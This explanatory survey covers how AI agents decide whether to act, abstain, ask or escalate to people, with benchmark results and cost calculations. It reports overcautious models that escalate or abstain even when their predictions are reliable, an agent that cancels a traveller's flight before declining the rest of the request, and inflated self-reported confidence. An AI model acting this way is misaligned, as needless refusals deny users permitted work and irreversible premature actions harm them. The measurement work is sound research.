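Shaikh proves that the best rule is still a threshold when such evidence keeps arriving, but the threshold changes over time. The proof assumes that successive pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the agent will succeed, which is unlikely for consecutive steps of the same reasoning. In a first test, a small coding model handed problems to a larger one partway through its work. This gave better results for the same cost than deciding after the small model had finished. But the test used a constant threshold, so it didn't measure the value of waiting for evidence.

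### From rejecting cases to choosing who decides

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate losses to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the best recognition system from them. Chow (1970) analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. This work introduced the reject option, which lets a system decline to answer when it is too uncertain.

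*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, such as a nine-day gap in tracking that fits both lost and delayed parcels, or it may be unlike anything in the training data, such as the shop's first parcel seized by customs. A confidence threshold works better for ambiguous cases, because a system can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unfamiliar. A separate check for unfamiliarity can send those cases to a clerk before the assistant makes a prediction.

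Research on selective prediction studies what a system gains by answering only some cases. Its basic measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and accuracy on those cases. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Coverage fell from 100% to 43.4%, while accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, so abstaining was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The prompt also encouraged abstention by stating that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

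A reject option depends only on how likely the system is to be wrong, not on whether a person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addresses this with a method called learning to defer. It trains one network to predict and another to decide which cases a person should handle. If the system keeps a case, training penalises the system's error. If it defers, training penalises the person's error and adds a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

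The two approaches can disagree about which cases to hand over. Suppose the assistant is right about 70% of damaged parcels and 85% of missing ones, while the clerk is right about 72% and 99%. If the assistant went by confidence alone, it would ask the clerk about the damaged parcels first. But if an error costs $40 and a review costs $5, asking about a damaged parcel costs $16.20 on average, while acting without asking costs $12. For a missing parcel, asking costs $5.40 and acting costs $6. The assistant should therefore ask about the missing parcels, even though it is more confident about them.

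In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag proposed a training objective that leads to the best deferral rule given enough data. They tested it on images in 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was 94% accurate in some categories and guessed in the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than deferring based on confidence. Otherwise, the two methods did about equally well. The gain was modest even though the expert's weaknesses were unusually clear-cut.

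The data for such training can be hard to obtain. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer generally needs a human decision for every training case, whereas fraud analysts might review only the most difficult 5%. A model trained to specialise in the cases it keeps may also be useless on the others, and so unable to advise the analysts or replace them when they are away. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, extended learning to defer to choose both an expert and the information that the expert receives. For the refund assistant, this means deciding whether a depot search would help the clerk enough to justify its price.

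### Judging the decision by what could be known

At a true 80% chance that the $40 parcel is lost, acting costs $8 on average. Asking costs $5, or $7 if the clerk is fallible, so escalation is justified. Yet in four out of five such cases the parcel really is lost and paying would have been right, so a tester who scores by outcome would call those escalations needless. Over 100 such cases, asking an infallible clerk costs $500 and acting costs $800. Training the assistant to avoid the 80 escalations the tester calls needless would therefore make the shop worse off.

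Bachar and colleagues label any escalation of a correct prediction as an unnecessary review cost. The label is reasonable for adding up actual costs over many cases to find the threshold with the lowest total. It is misleading only when a tester uses it to judge an individual decision to escalate.

People find it hard to ignore outcomes when judging a decision, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and extends life but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the bias with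 692 participants and found it even among those who said outcomes shouldn't count. Reviewers who provide reference judgments therefore shouldn't see how the case ended.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be informative in other ways. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome may be a clue that something went wrong in the decision. For example, a mistaken refund might prompt the shop to check the log and find that the assistant ignored a delivery receipt. Outcomes over many similar cases also reveal probabilities, which makes it possible to check calibration.

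A fair reference judgment is based on the evidence available to the assistant, not on what it believed. If the assistant ignored the delivery receipt and was 95% sure that the parcel was lost, paying was reasonable given its belief but not given the evidence. Testers also have to decide whether to count evidence that the assistant could easily have looked up but didn't. If they leave it out, they could end up judging careless payments reasonable just because the assistant never checked anything.

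### What miscalibration costs

In the earlier calibration example, the assistant claimed 90% confidence that each of 200 parcels was lost, but only 75% of them were. If each mistake costs $40 and a review by a clerk who is never wrong costs $5, the assistant acts on all 200, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.875. Acting costs an average of $10 per parcel, $5 more than a review, so the overconfidence costs the shop $1,000. If the clerk is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs an average of $7, including the cost of the clerk's mistakes, and the overconfidence costs the shop $600.

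Miscalibration costs money only when the stated confidence and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss per case is the distance from the true probability to the threshold, multiplied by the cost of an error. For these parcels, that is (0.875 − 0.75) × $40 = $5. If the assistant instead claimed 60% for parcels that were lost 80% of the time, its calibration error would be larger, but its decision to ask would still be right. The expected calibration error doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated without the threshold.

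Shaikh gives a general bound on the extra cost that miscalibration can cause, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated decision rule. That conclusion depends on whether the assistant can identify some cases that are safe to handle alone. In the same example, the assistant claimed 60% confidence for another 300 parcels, and was correct on 60% of them. After perfect recalibration, its confidence would be 60% for these parcels and 75% for the other 200. Both are below the threshold, so it would ask about all 500. This would cost $2,500 instead of $3,500, but the assistant would no longer save the clerk any checks.

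Adjusting the threshold can compensate for errors that follow a pattern. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if the refund assistant is overconfident when it concludes that a parcel is lost but not when it concludes that one is late, the shop could require higher confidence only for the conclusion that a parcel is lost.

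### The thresholds of eight language models

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where language models set this threshold when nobody tells them the costs. It tested eight models from four families on four prediction tasks built from real records: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

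In each test, the AI model first received a case and made a prediction. It usually also received an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The AI model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or hand the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sampled 250 cases for each condition, or 50 when the models used extended reasoning.

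They plotted how often each model escalated at different accuracy levels, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56%; Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 53%; GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92%; Llama 3.3 70B: above 100% |
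| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong, since the models were given no costs. But with the shop's costs, a model that acts on 60% accurate predictions loses $16 per case on average to avoid a $5 review. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. The fitted threshold is a rough summary, because some models escalated more at certain higher accuracy levels than at lower ones.

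To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure. If a model then escalated 30% of cases, the same share as when told that the accuracy was 85%, they took its belief to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated belief of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points underconfident on loans and 27 points overconfident on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model keeps the same threshold when the figure is removed. A model that becomes more cautious because it has less information would look underconfident, even if its belief about its accuracy hadn't changed.

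Moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save tested whether the patterns also held outside ordinary agent tasks. When given the accuracy figure, the six models escalated between 68% and 98% of these cases. Qwen3.5-9B decided almost a third itself, which is too many if a person must make every such decision.

### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which gives an accuracy threshold of 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when accuracy was below that threshold or acted when it was above, whether or not the individual prediction was right.

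| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length, but GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone. In the rows without costs, the models had no information about the 75% threshold, so those scores only show how well their default behaviour happened to fit it.

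In another experiment, models barely responded to the penalty for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain on exam questions, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The shop's costs correspond to a penalty of seven points, which again gives a confidence threshold of 7/8, or 0.875, for answering. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding made little difference.

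Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of ten points or more, but every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining from every question. The threshold helped mainly by making the models abstain more, because their stated confidence was too inflated to identify questions worth answering.

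GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick were tested in both experiments. They handed over most decisions in the first but kept answering in the second, even when the penalty was severe. The implicit threshold therefore seems to depend on the task and the wording as well as the model, so operators should measure it with their own prompts and cases.

Kumaran and colleagues gave models the threshold itself instead of having them work it out from costs. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. With 80% confidence and an instructed threshold of only 46%, it should always have answered, but it abstained half the time. Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained under the same instructions, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings. At an instructed threshold of 100%, 13 of them made the model abstain more than 80% of the time, and the researchers used the one with the highest abstention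 rate.

In an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, strengthening or weakening the internal activity associated with confidence moved the model's abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. These models evidently use confidence to decide whether to abstain, but they don't reliably apply the threshold they are given. Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead, if it has a trustworthy probability to compare against it.

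### Training a model to follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. The model learned to read the accuracy figure, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. For the shop, a mistake costs eight times as much as a review, so at 80% accuracy the result is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the model should escalate.

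After this training, the model made the right decision in 100% of cases in nearly every test, and its lowest score was 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film task, which it was not trained on. But the tests used the same six cost ratios as the training, so they don't show whether the model can handle new ones.

This near-perfect result depends on giving the model an accuracy figure. Without one, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The guess matters little when a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, because the threshold is 98% and almost any estimate leads to escalation. When a mistake costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, close to the invented figures, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were right.

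The training therefore taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. The refund assistant would need to get that probability from another source, such as the shop's verified cases. For example, the shop could tell the assistant that only 75% of the claims it made with 0.9 confidence were right.

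## Tests of whether agents ask for help when they should

An agent can compare its chance of being right with a cost threshold only if it can estimate that chance reliably. Testers can avoid this difficulty by creating cases in which the agent needs a fact that it can neither find nor guess, so it will almost certainly fail unless it asks.

### Creating a case that requires help

The tester starts with a task that the agent can do and changes it so that the agent should ask for help. Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant for $80 back for a missing parcel. The tester can remove a needed fact, such as which account should receive the money. They can make the request ambiguous by giving the customer five missing parcels, so that "my parcel" could mean any of them. Or they can add a contradiction, such as one policy page that requires a refund to the original card and another that requires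 store credit.

The tester then has to check that the change works. Agents should nearly always fail the task when they have nobody to ask. If they often succeed, the missing fact was unnecessary or easy to guess. They should nearly always succeed when given the fact at the start. If they don't, the task is too hard, and failing it doesn't show bad judgment about asking.

*EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, shows why the first check matters. Four models attempted 28 tasks with an unclear request, and 78 of the 112 scored runs ended in the correct state. Reviewers read those 78 runs and found that in 69 of them the agent had chosen an item while at least two plausible ones remained. The agent had first received an answer that settled which item to choose in only 3 of the 78, so guessing evidently works in most of these tasks.

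### Cases in which asking is unnecessary

An agent that always asks for help would pass any test made only of cases where it should ask. Testers therefore also need control cases, in which the agent already has the fact it needs or can look it up.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports how often a model asks for clarification on ambiguous and clear questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might ask for an amount without specifying a year, although the table covers two. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could choose at each turn whether to ask or answer. It asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, so its rate on ambiguous questions is not evidence that it could recognise them.

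After training with the researchers' method, CIGAsk, the same model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. It can now tell them apart, but most of its questions would still be needless, because only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous. Given 1,000 queries, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so only 39% of its questions would be needed (its precision). If half the queries were ambiguous, its precision would be 77%. Testers should therefore report both asking rates, so that operators can calculate the precision for their own mix of queries.

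A detail missing from the request may still be available elsewhere. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a user's phone, distinguishes between missing details that an agent can find in the user's history and those that only the user knows. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the details that only the user knew. Depending on the agent, 60% to 77% of the questions were necessary.

### How HiL-Bench works

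*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, is the most detailed test of this kind. It consists of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks, each with three to five gaps added. Of the 1,131 gaps, which the paper calls blockers, about 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how quick a stop must be.

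Each blocker needs one exact answer that the agent can't find in its files or guess. Common defaults such as three retries don't qualify, since an experienced programmer would choose them without being told. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models succeeded in at most 5% of attempts without help and at least one model succeeded in close to 90% when given all the answers.

An agent can discover most of the blockers only after it starts work. For example, it may need to open the database to learn that seven columns could hold the "overall" rating. To confirm this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database.

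Agents ask questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it replies only that the question is irrelevant. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The fixed replies make scores reproducible, but the tool is less helpful than most colleagues because it rejects questions that are too broad and answers only one part of a question that covers two blockers.

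The main score, Ask-F1, is an F1 score in which precision is the share of questions that target a blocker and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with 5 blockers, and 4 of the questions each uncover a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%, so Ask-F1 makes it much harder to score well by asking too many questions.

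### What the models did

Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts per task and counted a success if at least one attempt passed.

| Model | Success with all facts | Success when it must ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
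| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the best success rates, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. A longer table in the appendix of the May 2026 version and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page both agree with 39.3% and 9.4%. The text's average Ask-F1 scores also don't match the rows above, so the text probably describes an earlier set of runs.

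The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task. Each question can uncover at most one of about four blockers, so the model's recall could hardly have exceeded 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and found far more blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions didn't uncover one.

Success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, it finds all four in only 14% of attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual 39.3%. The model's success rate therefore understates how well it judges individual blockers.

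Among the newer models in the longer table, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27% with an Ask-F1 of 42%. The leaderboard gives margins of error of about five percentage points for the strongest models it lists, so the two-point gap in success rate isn't enough to rank them.

All these results came from agents running on the same basic software. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in commercial coding products and found that instructions made a large difference. The researchers told the agents that they would fail unless they asked questions, and forbade them to infer answers from existing code. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, then asked almost ten times as many questions, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, rose from 3% to only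 15% with the best instructions tried. Such instructions suit a test in which every task has gaps. In ordinary work they would also produce needless questions, but the test had no control tasks to measure how many.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to 1 more point in proportion to the share of blockers found.

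These rewards strongly favour asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. A question then raises the expected score whenever its chance of success is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. An operator whose staff dislike interruptions would want a higher penalty.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and task success all improved. Each version also improved on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That may be true, but a model could also improve by learning to expect gaps, since every task contains them and both sets share the same design and simulated colleague. The CIGAsk training guards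 against this by including clear questions and deducting points when the model asks about them.

### Where Ask-F1 and cost disagree

For simple decisions about whether to ask, F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). A false alarm and a miss therefore count equally, even if one does more harm than the other, and cases where the agent correctly doesn't ask are not counted.

Suppose two refund assistants handle the same 100 requests, 20 of which require asking a clerk. Each question costs $5, and each failure to ask when required leads to a $40 mistake.

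| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 12 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 30 | 3 |
| Precision | 37.5% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 52.9% | 68.6% |
| Cost of questions | $240 | $75 |
| Cost of mistakes | $80 | $320 |
| Total cost | $320 | $395 |

B has a much higher F1 score than A, but it costs the shop $75 more. A asks 33 more questions, which cost $165, and avoids six more mistakes, so it is the better choice whenever a mistake costs more than $27.50. If a mistake cost only $10, B would be cheaper, at $155 against $260 for A. The F1 scores would not change, because the formula doesn't include costs.

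If the shop adds 900 clear requests and A handles all of them without asking, the share of clear requests on which A asks a needless question falls from 30 in 80 to 30 in 980, but its F1 remains 52.9%. A version of F1 that gives misses more weight would rank A above B, but it would still leave out the clear requests that an agent handles without asking. The tester can avoid both problems by publishing the four counts, since each operator can then decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

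HiL-Bench measures precision over questions and recall over blockers. An agent that needs two attempts to phrase a good question therefore loses precision even if it ends up with the right answer. This is a reasonable way to discourage pestering people, but it treats a follow-up question like a pointless one.

### Asking, stopping and transferring

When an agent asks, it keeps the task and continues once it has the answer. When it stops, it doesn't take the action and explains why. When it transfers the case, a person takes over. The refund assistant should ask which of five parcels the customer means, stop if the customer has already received the refund, and transfer the case if it suspects fraud that only a clerk may investigate. The shop pays nothing at that moment in any of these cases, so checking only for a payment can't distinguish the three responses.

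Asking for permission also differs from asking for information, because an agent may need permission no matter how sure it is. *DelegationBench* (2026) scores the two separately and continues the test after the agent has asked. If the person refuses permission, the benchmark checks the system's state to see whether the agent complied.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should act on one task in each pair but refuse or ask on the other, because of a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The eight kinds of change include missing details, conflicting requirements, failed tools and newly discovered risks. In 166 pairs, the agent can recognise the problem before it acts, while in the other 97 it can do so only by using its tools.

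The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right, so the control cases count toward it. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability p gets both tasks right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

In about half the pairs, the agent is asked to take an action that changes something, such as sending an email. For these, software checks whether the agent took the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message shows that it acted or abstained. To pass, both results must match the expected behaviour. In the remaining tasks, the agent is asked only for information, so scoring relies on GPT-5.4 alone.

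Liu and colleagues ran 17 models once on each task. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. An agent that was right 77% of the time on each side of a pair, independently, would also score about 59%. The models' ability to abstain was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks. Three people each reviewed 100 of the pairs and considered 94% to 98% of them well designed. GPT-5.4 wrote the environments and was also one of the models tested, so its own score should be treated with some caution.

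Some agents acted first and abstained afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, an agent might cancel the flight, find no window seat on the next one, and explain that it can't complete the request. The explanation is accurate, but the traveller no longer has a flight. A judge that reads only the final message could pass this run, but the check on actions catches it.

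Tests also differ in what they count as asking. AgentAbstain accepts either a clear refusal or a question. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with incomplete instructions, requires an explicit request for information or permission, so stopping alone doesn't count. If the refund assistant replied, "I can't pay this because five parcels match", it would pass AgentAbstain but wouldn't count as asking in *AM-Bench*. Results from the two are therefore not comparable, and automated judges add further inconsistency when they disagree about individual cases.

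To judge a transfer, the tester also needs to know when the agent had enough evidence to give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) marks this point in each run of a coding agent that faces a fault in its environment. An agent is too persistent if it continues fruitlessly past that point, and it gives up too early if it hands over before then or while a repair is still possible. The refund assistant, for example, shouldn't send a case to a clerk just because a tracking page fails to load once.

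### Early and late questions

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much supplying a missing fact helps at different points in a task. They prevented agents from asking questions and instead inserted the fact as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent typically needed with full instructions. They also ran each task with full instructions and with no clarification. In total, they did 6,048 runs, using 84 task variants from three benchmarks and up to four models.

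The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that take about 6 to 20 actions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the agent lacked either the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use).

| | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
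| Input missing | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

On these short tasks, the 10% point falls at the first or second action. Learning the goal then is almost as good as knowing it from the beginning, but the benefit shrinks from 38 percentage points to 10 by the 30% mark. Gulati and colleagues conclude that timing matters less for missing inputs and that clarifying them remains useful until about halfway. The figures give that conclusion little support, because the benefit for inputs drops from 13 points to 3 over the same interval, so about three quarters of the benefit disappears in both cases.

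They also state that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. That fits the 25% for very late inputs, but the late results for goals are only one point below the baseline. In software repair, agents told about a missing constraint at the 90% mark succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% when they were never told. Some groups contained as few as five combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

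In 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, agents could choose whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models now have successors that may behave differently.

An agent can't ask all its questions at the start, since Claude Opus 4.6 found so few of HiL-Bench's gaps before it could explore. But an agent can often explore without changing anything. The refund assistant can open the customer's orders and both policy pages, then ask about whatever is still unclear before it pays the refund. The agent that cancelled the flight did these steps in the wrong order.

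### Models released since mid-2026

HiL-Bench's published tables don't include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models, but *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score on several of them. Its 49 cases come from real business projects that each took engineers more than a month. In one, a customer wants each warehouse stack to hold one type of product but doesn't mention that different batches count as different types. The cases contain 266 such unstated requirements in total. Agents can question a simulated customer in up to 30 exchanges and must then produce a working solution. A quality score of 1 means the solution matches the one the customer originally accepted.

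| Model (same agent software) | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solution quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 83.6% | 48.8% | 0.55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 66.8% | 47.5% | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.3% | 68.2% | 46.4% | 0.52 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.6% | 55.0% | 43.3% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.5% | 47.1% | 40.4% | 0.39 |

GPT-6 Astra asked about far more of the requirements than GLM-5.3, with recall 17 points higher, yet their Ask-F1 scores differ by little more than one point. The difference in recall probably matters more when a single missed rule can make a plan worthless. GPT-6 Astra's 84% recall on FDE-Bench is not evidence that it would do better on HiL-Bench than GPT-5.5, whose recall there was 53%. FDE-Bench instructs agents to find out what is missing before they begin, so it tests what they ask after being told to ask.

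OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. FDE-Bench provides better evidence that the model's questions are broad than that they are focused, since nearly two thirds matched no listed requirement. Some of those may still have been sensible questions about matters the engineers hadn't recorded. Testing whether the model waits when it should would require paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain.

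## Counting missed and needless escalations in live services

A test designer knows which tasks require a question because the designer removed the facts that the agent needs. In a live service, nobody has a list of such tasks. Clerks can spot needless escalations because they read the requests that the refund assistant hands over. But they don't read the requests that it handles alone, so a missed escalation looks like a routine success unless someone complains.

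Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests in a month and escalates 1,000 of them. Clerks judge, from the evidence the assistant had at the time, that 700 of these escalations were justified and 300 needless, so its precision is 70%. Its recall also depends on how many of the other 9,000 requests should have gone to a clerk, and the shop's records don't show that. Precision isn't a substitute for recall, because the assistant can raise its precision by escalating only the most obvious cases.

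### Auditing the requests that nobody reviewed

To estimate misses, the shop can pick 300 of the 9,000 requests at random and ask clerks whether the assistant should have escalated them. If the clerks find 6 such requests, or 2% of the sample, there are about 180 misses among the 9,000. With 700 correct escalations, recall is then 700 / (700 + 180), or about 80%.

That figure is imprecise because it rests on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so there could be about 80 to 390 misses, and recall could be between about 64% and 89%. Auditing 1,200 requests and finding 24 misses would narrow the range for recall to between 72% and 85%, but the clerks would then audit more requests than the assistant escalates.

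Auditing riskier requests more often gives more information for the same work. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 requests look risky, perhaps because the assistant's confidence was barely above the threshold or the customer wrote again within a week. The shop audits 100 of these and finds 14 misses. It also audits 200 of the 8,000 that look safe and finds 1. Each audited risky request represents 10 requests and each audited safe-looking one represents 40, so the estimated total is 14 × 10 + 1 × 40 = 180 misses. Applying the overall audit rate of 5% (15 misses in 300 requests) to all 9,000 would give 450, which is far too high because risky requests make up a larger share of the audit than of the total.

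If those rates are the true ones, the standard error (how far the estimate typically strays by chance) falls from about 73 misses to about 53. A purely random audit would need about 570 reviews to match that. However, a second miss among the 200 safe-looking requests would have raised the estimate to 220, so the shop can't rule out a much higher number of misses without auditing more safe-looking requests. It can't skip these requests either, because they will include an overconfident assistant's worst mistakes, such as being wrongly 95% sure that a parcel is lost.

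Auditors' mistakes matter more when misses are rare. If clerks wrongly flag 1% of the properly handled requests in the random audit, they add about 3 false misses to the 6 real ones, and the estimate rises from 180 to 270. A second clerk should check every flagged request and some of the unflagged ones. Clerks who know that the assistant acted alone may assume it had good reason, so it would also help to hide its decision and mix in some escalated requests.

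### Interruptions as a clue to missed questions

Some agents have users who watch them work and can step in. When a user interrupts a coding agent to supply a missing fact, the agent may have failed to ask for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares interruptions with the questions that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked unprompted, using data from late 2025 and early 2026.

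Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is consistent with the agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The reasons it stopped give a rough idea of which questions were unnecessary. In 12% of its stops, the agent needed credentials or access, which it usually cannot get any other way. In 35%, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and many users would probably have accepted whichever it picked.

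Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, and these are the most likely to be missed escalations. Many of the other interruptions did not happen because the agent had failed to ask a question. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Claude sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories, so the percentages also depend on its judgment.

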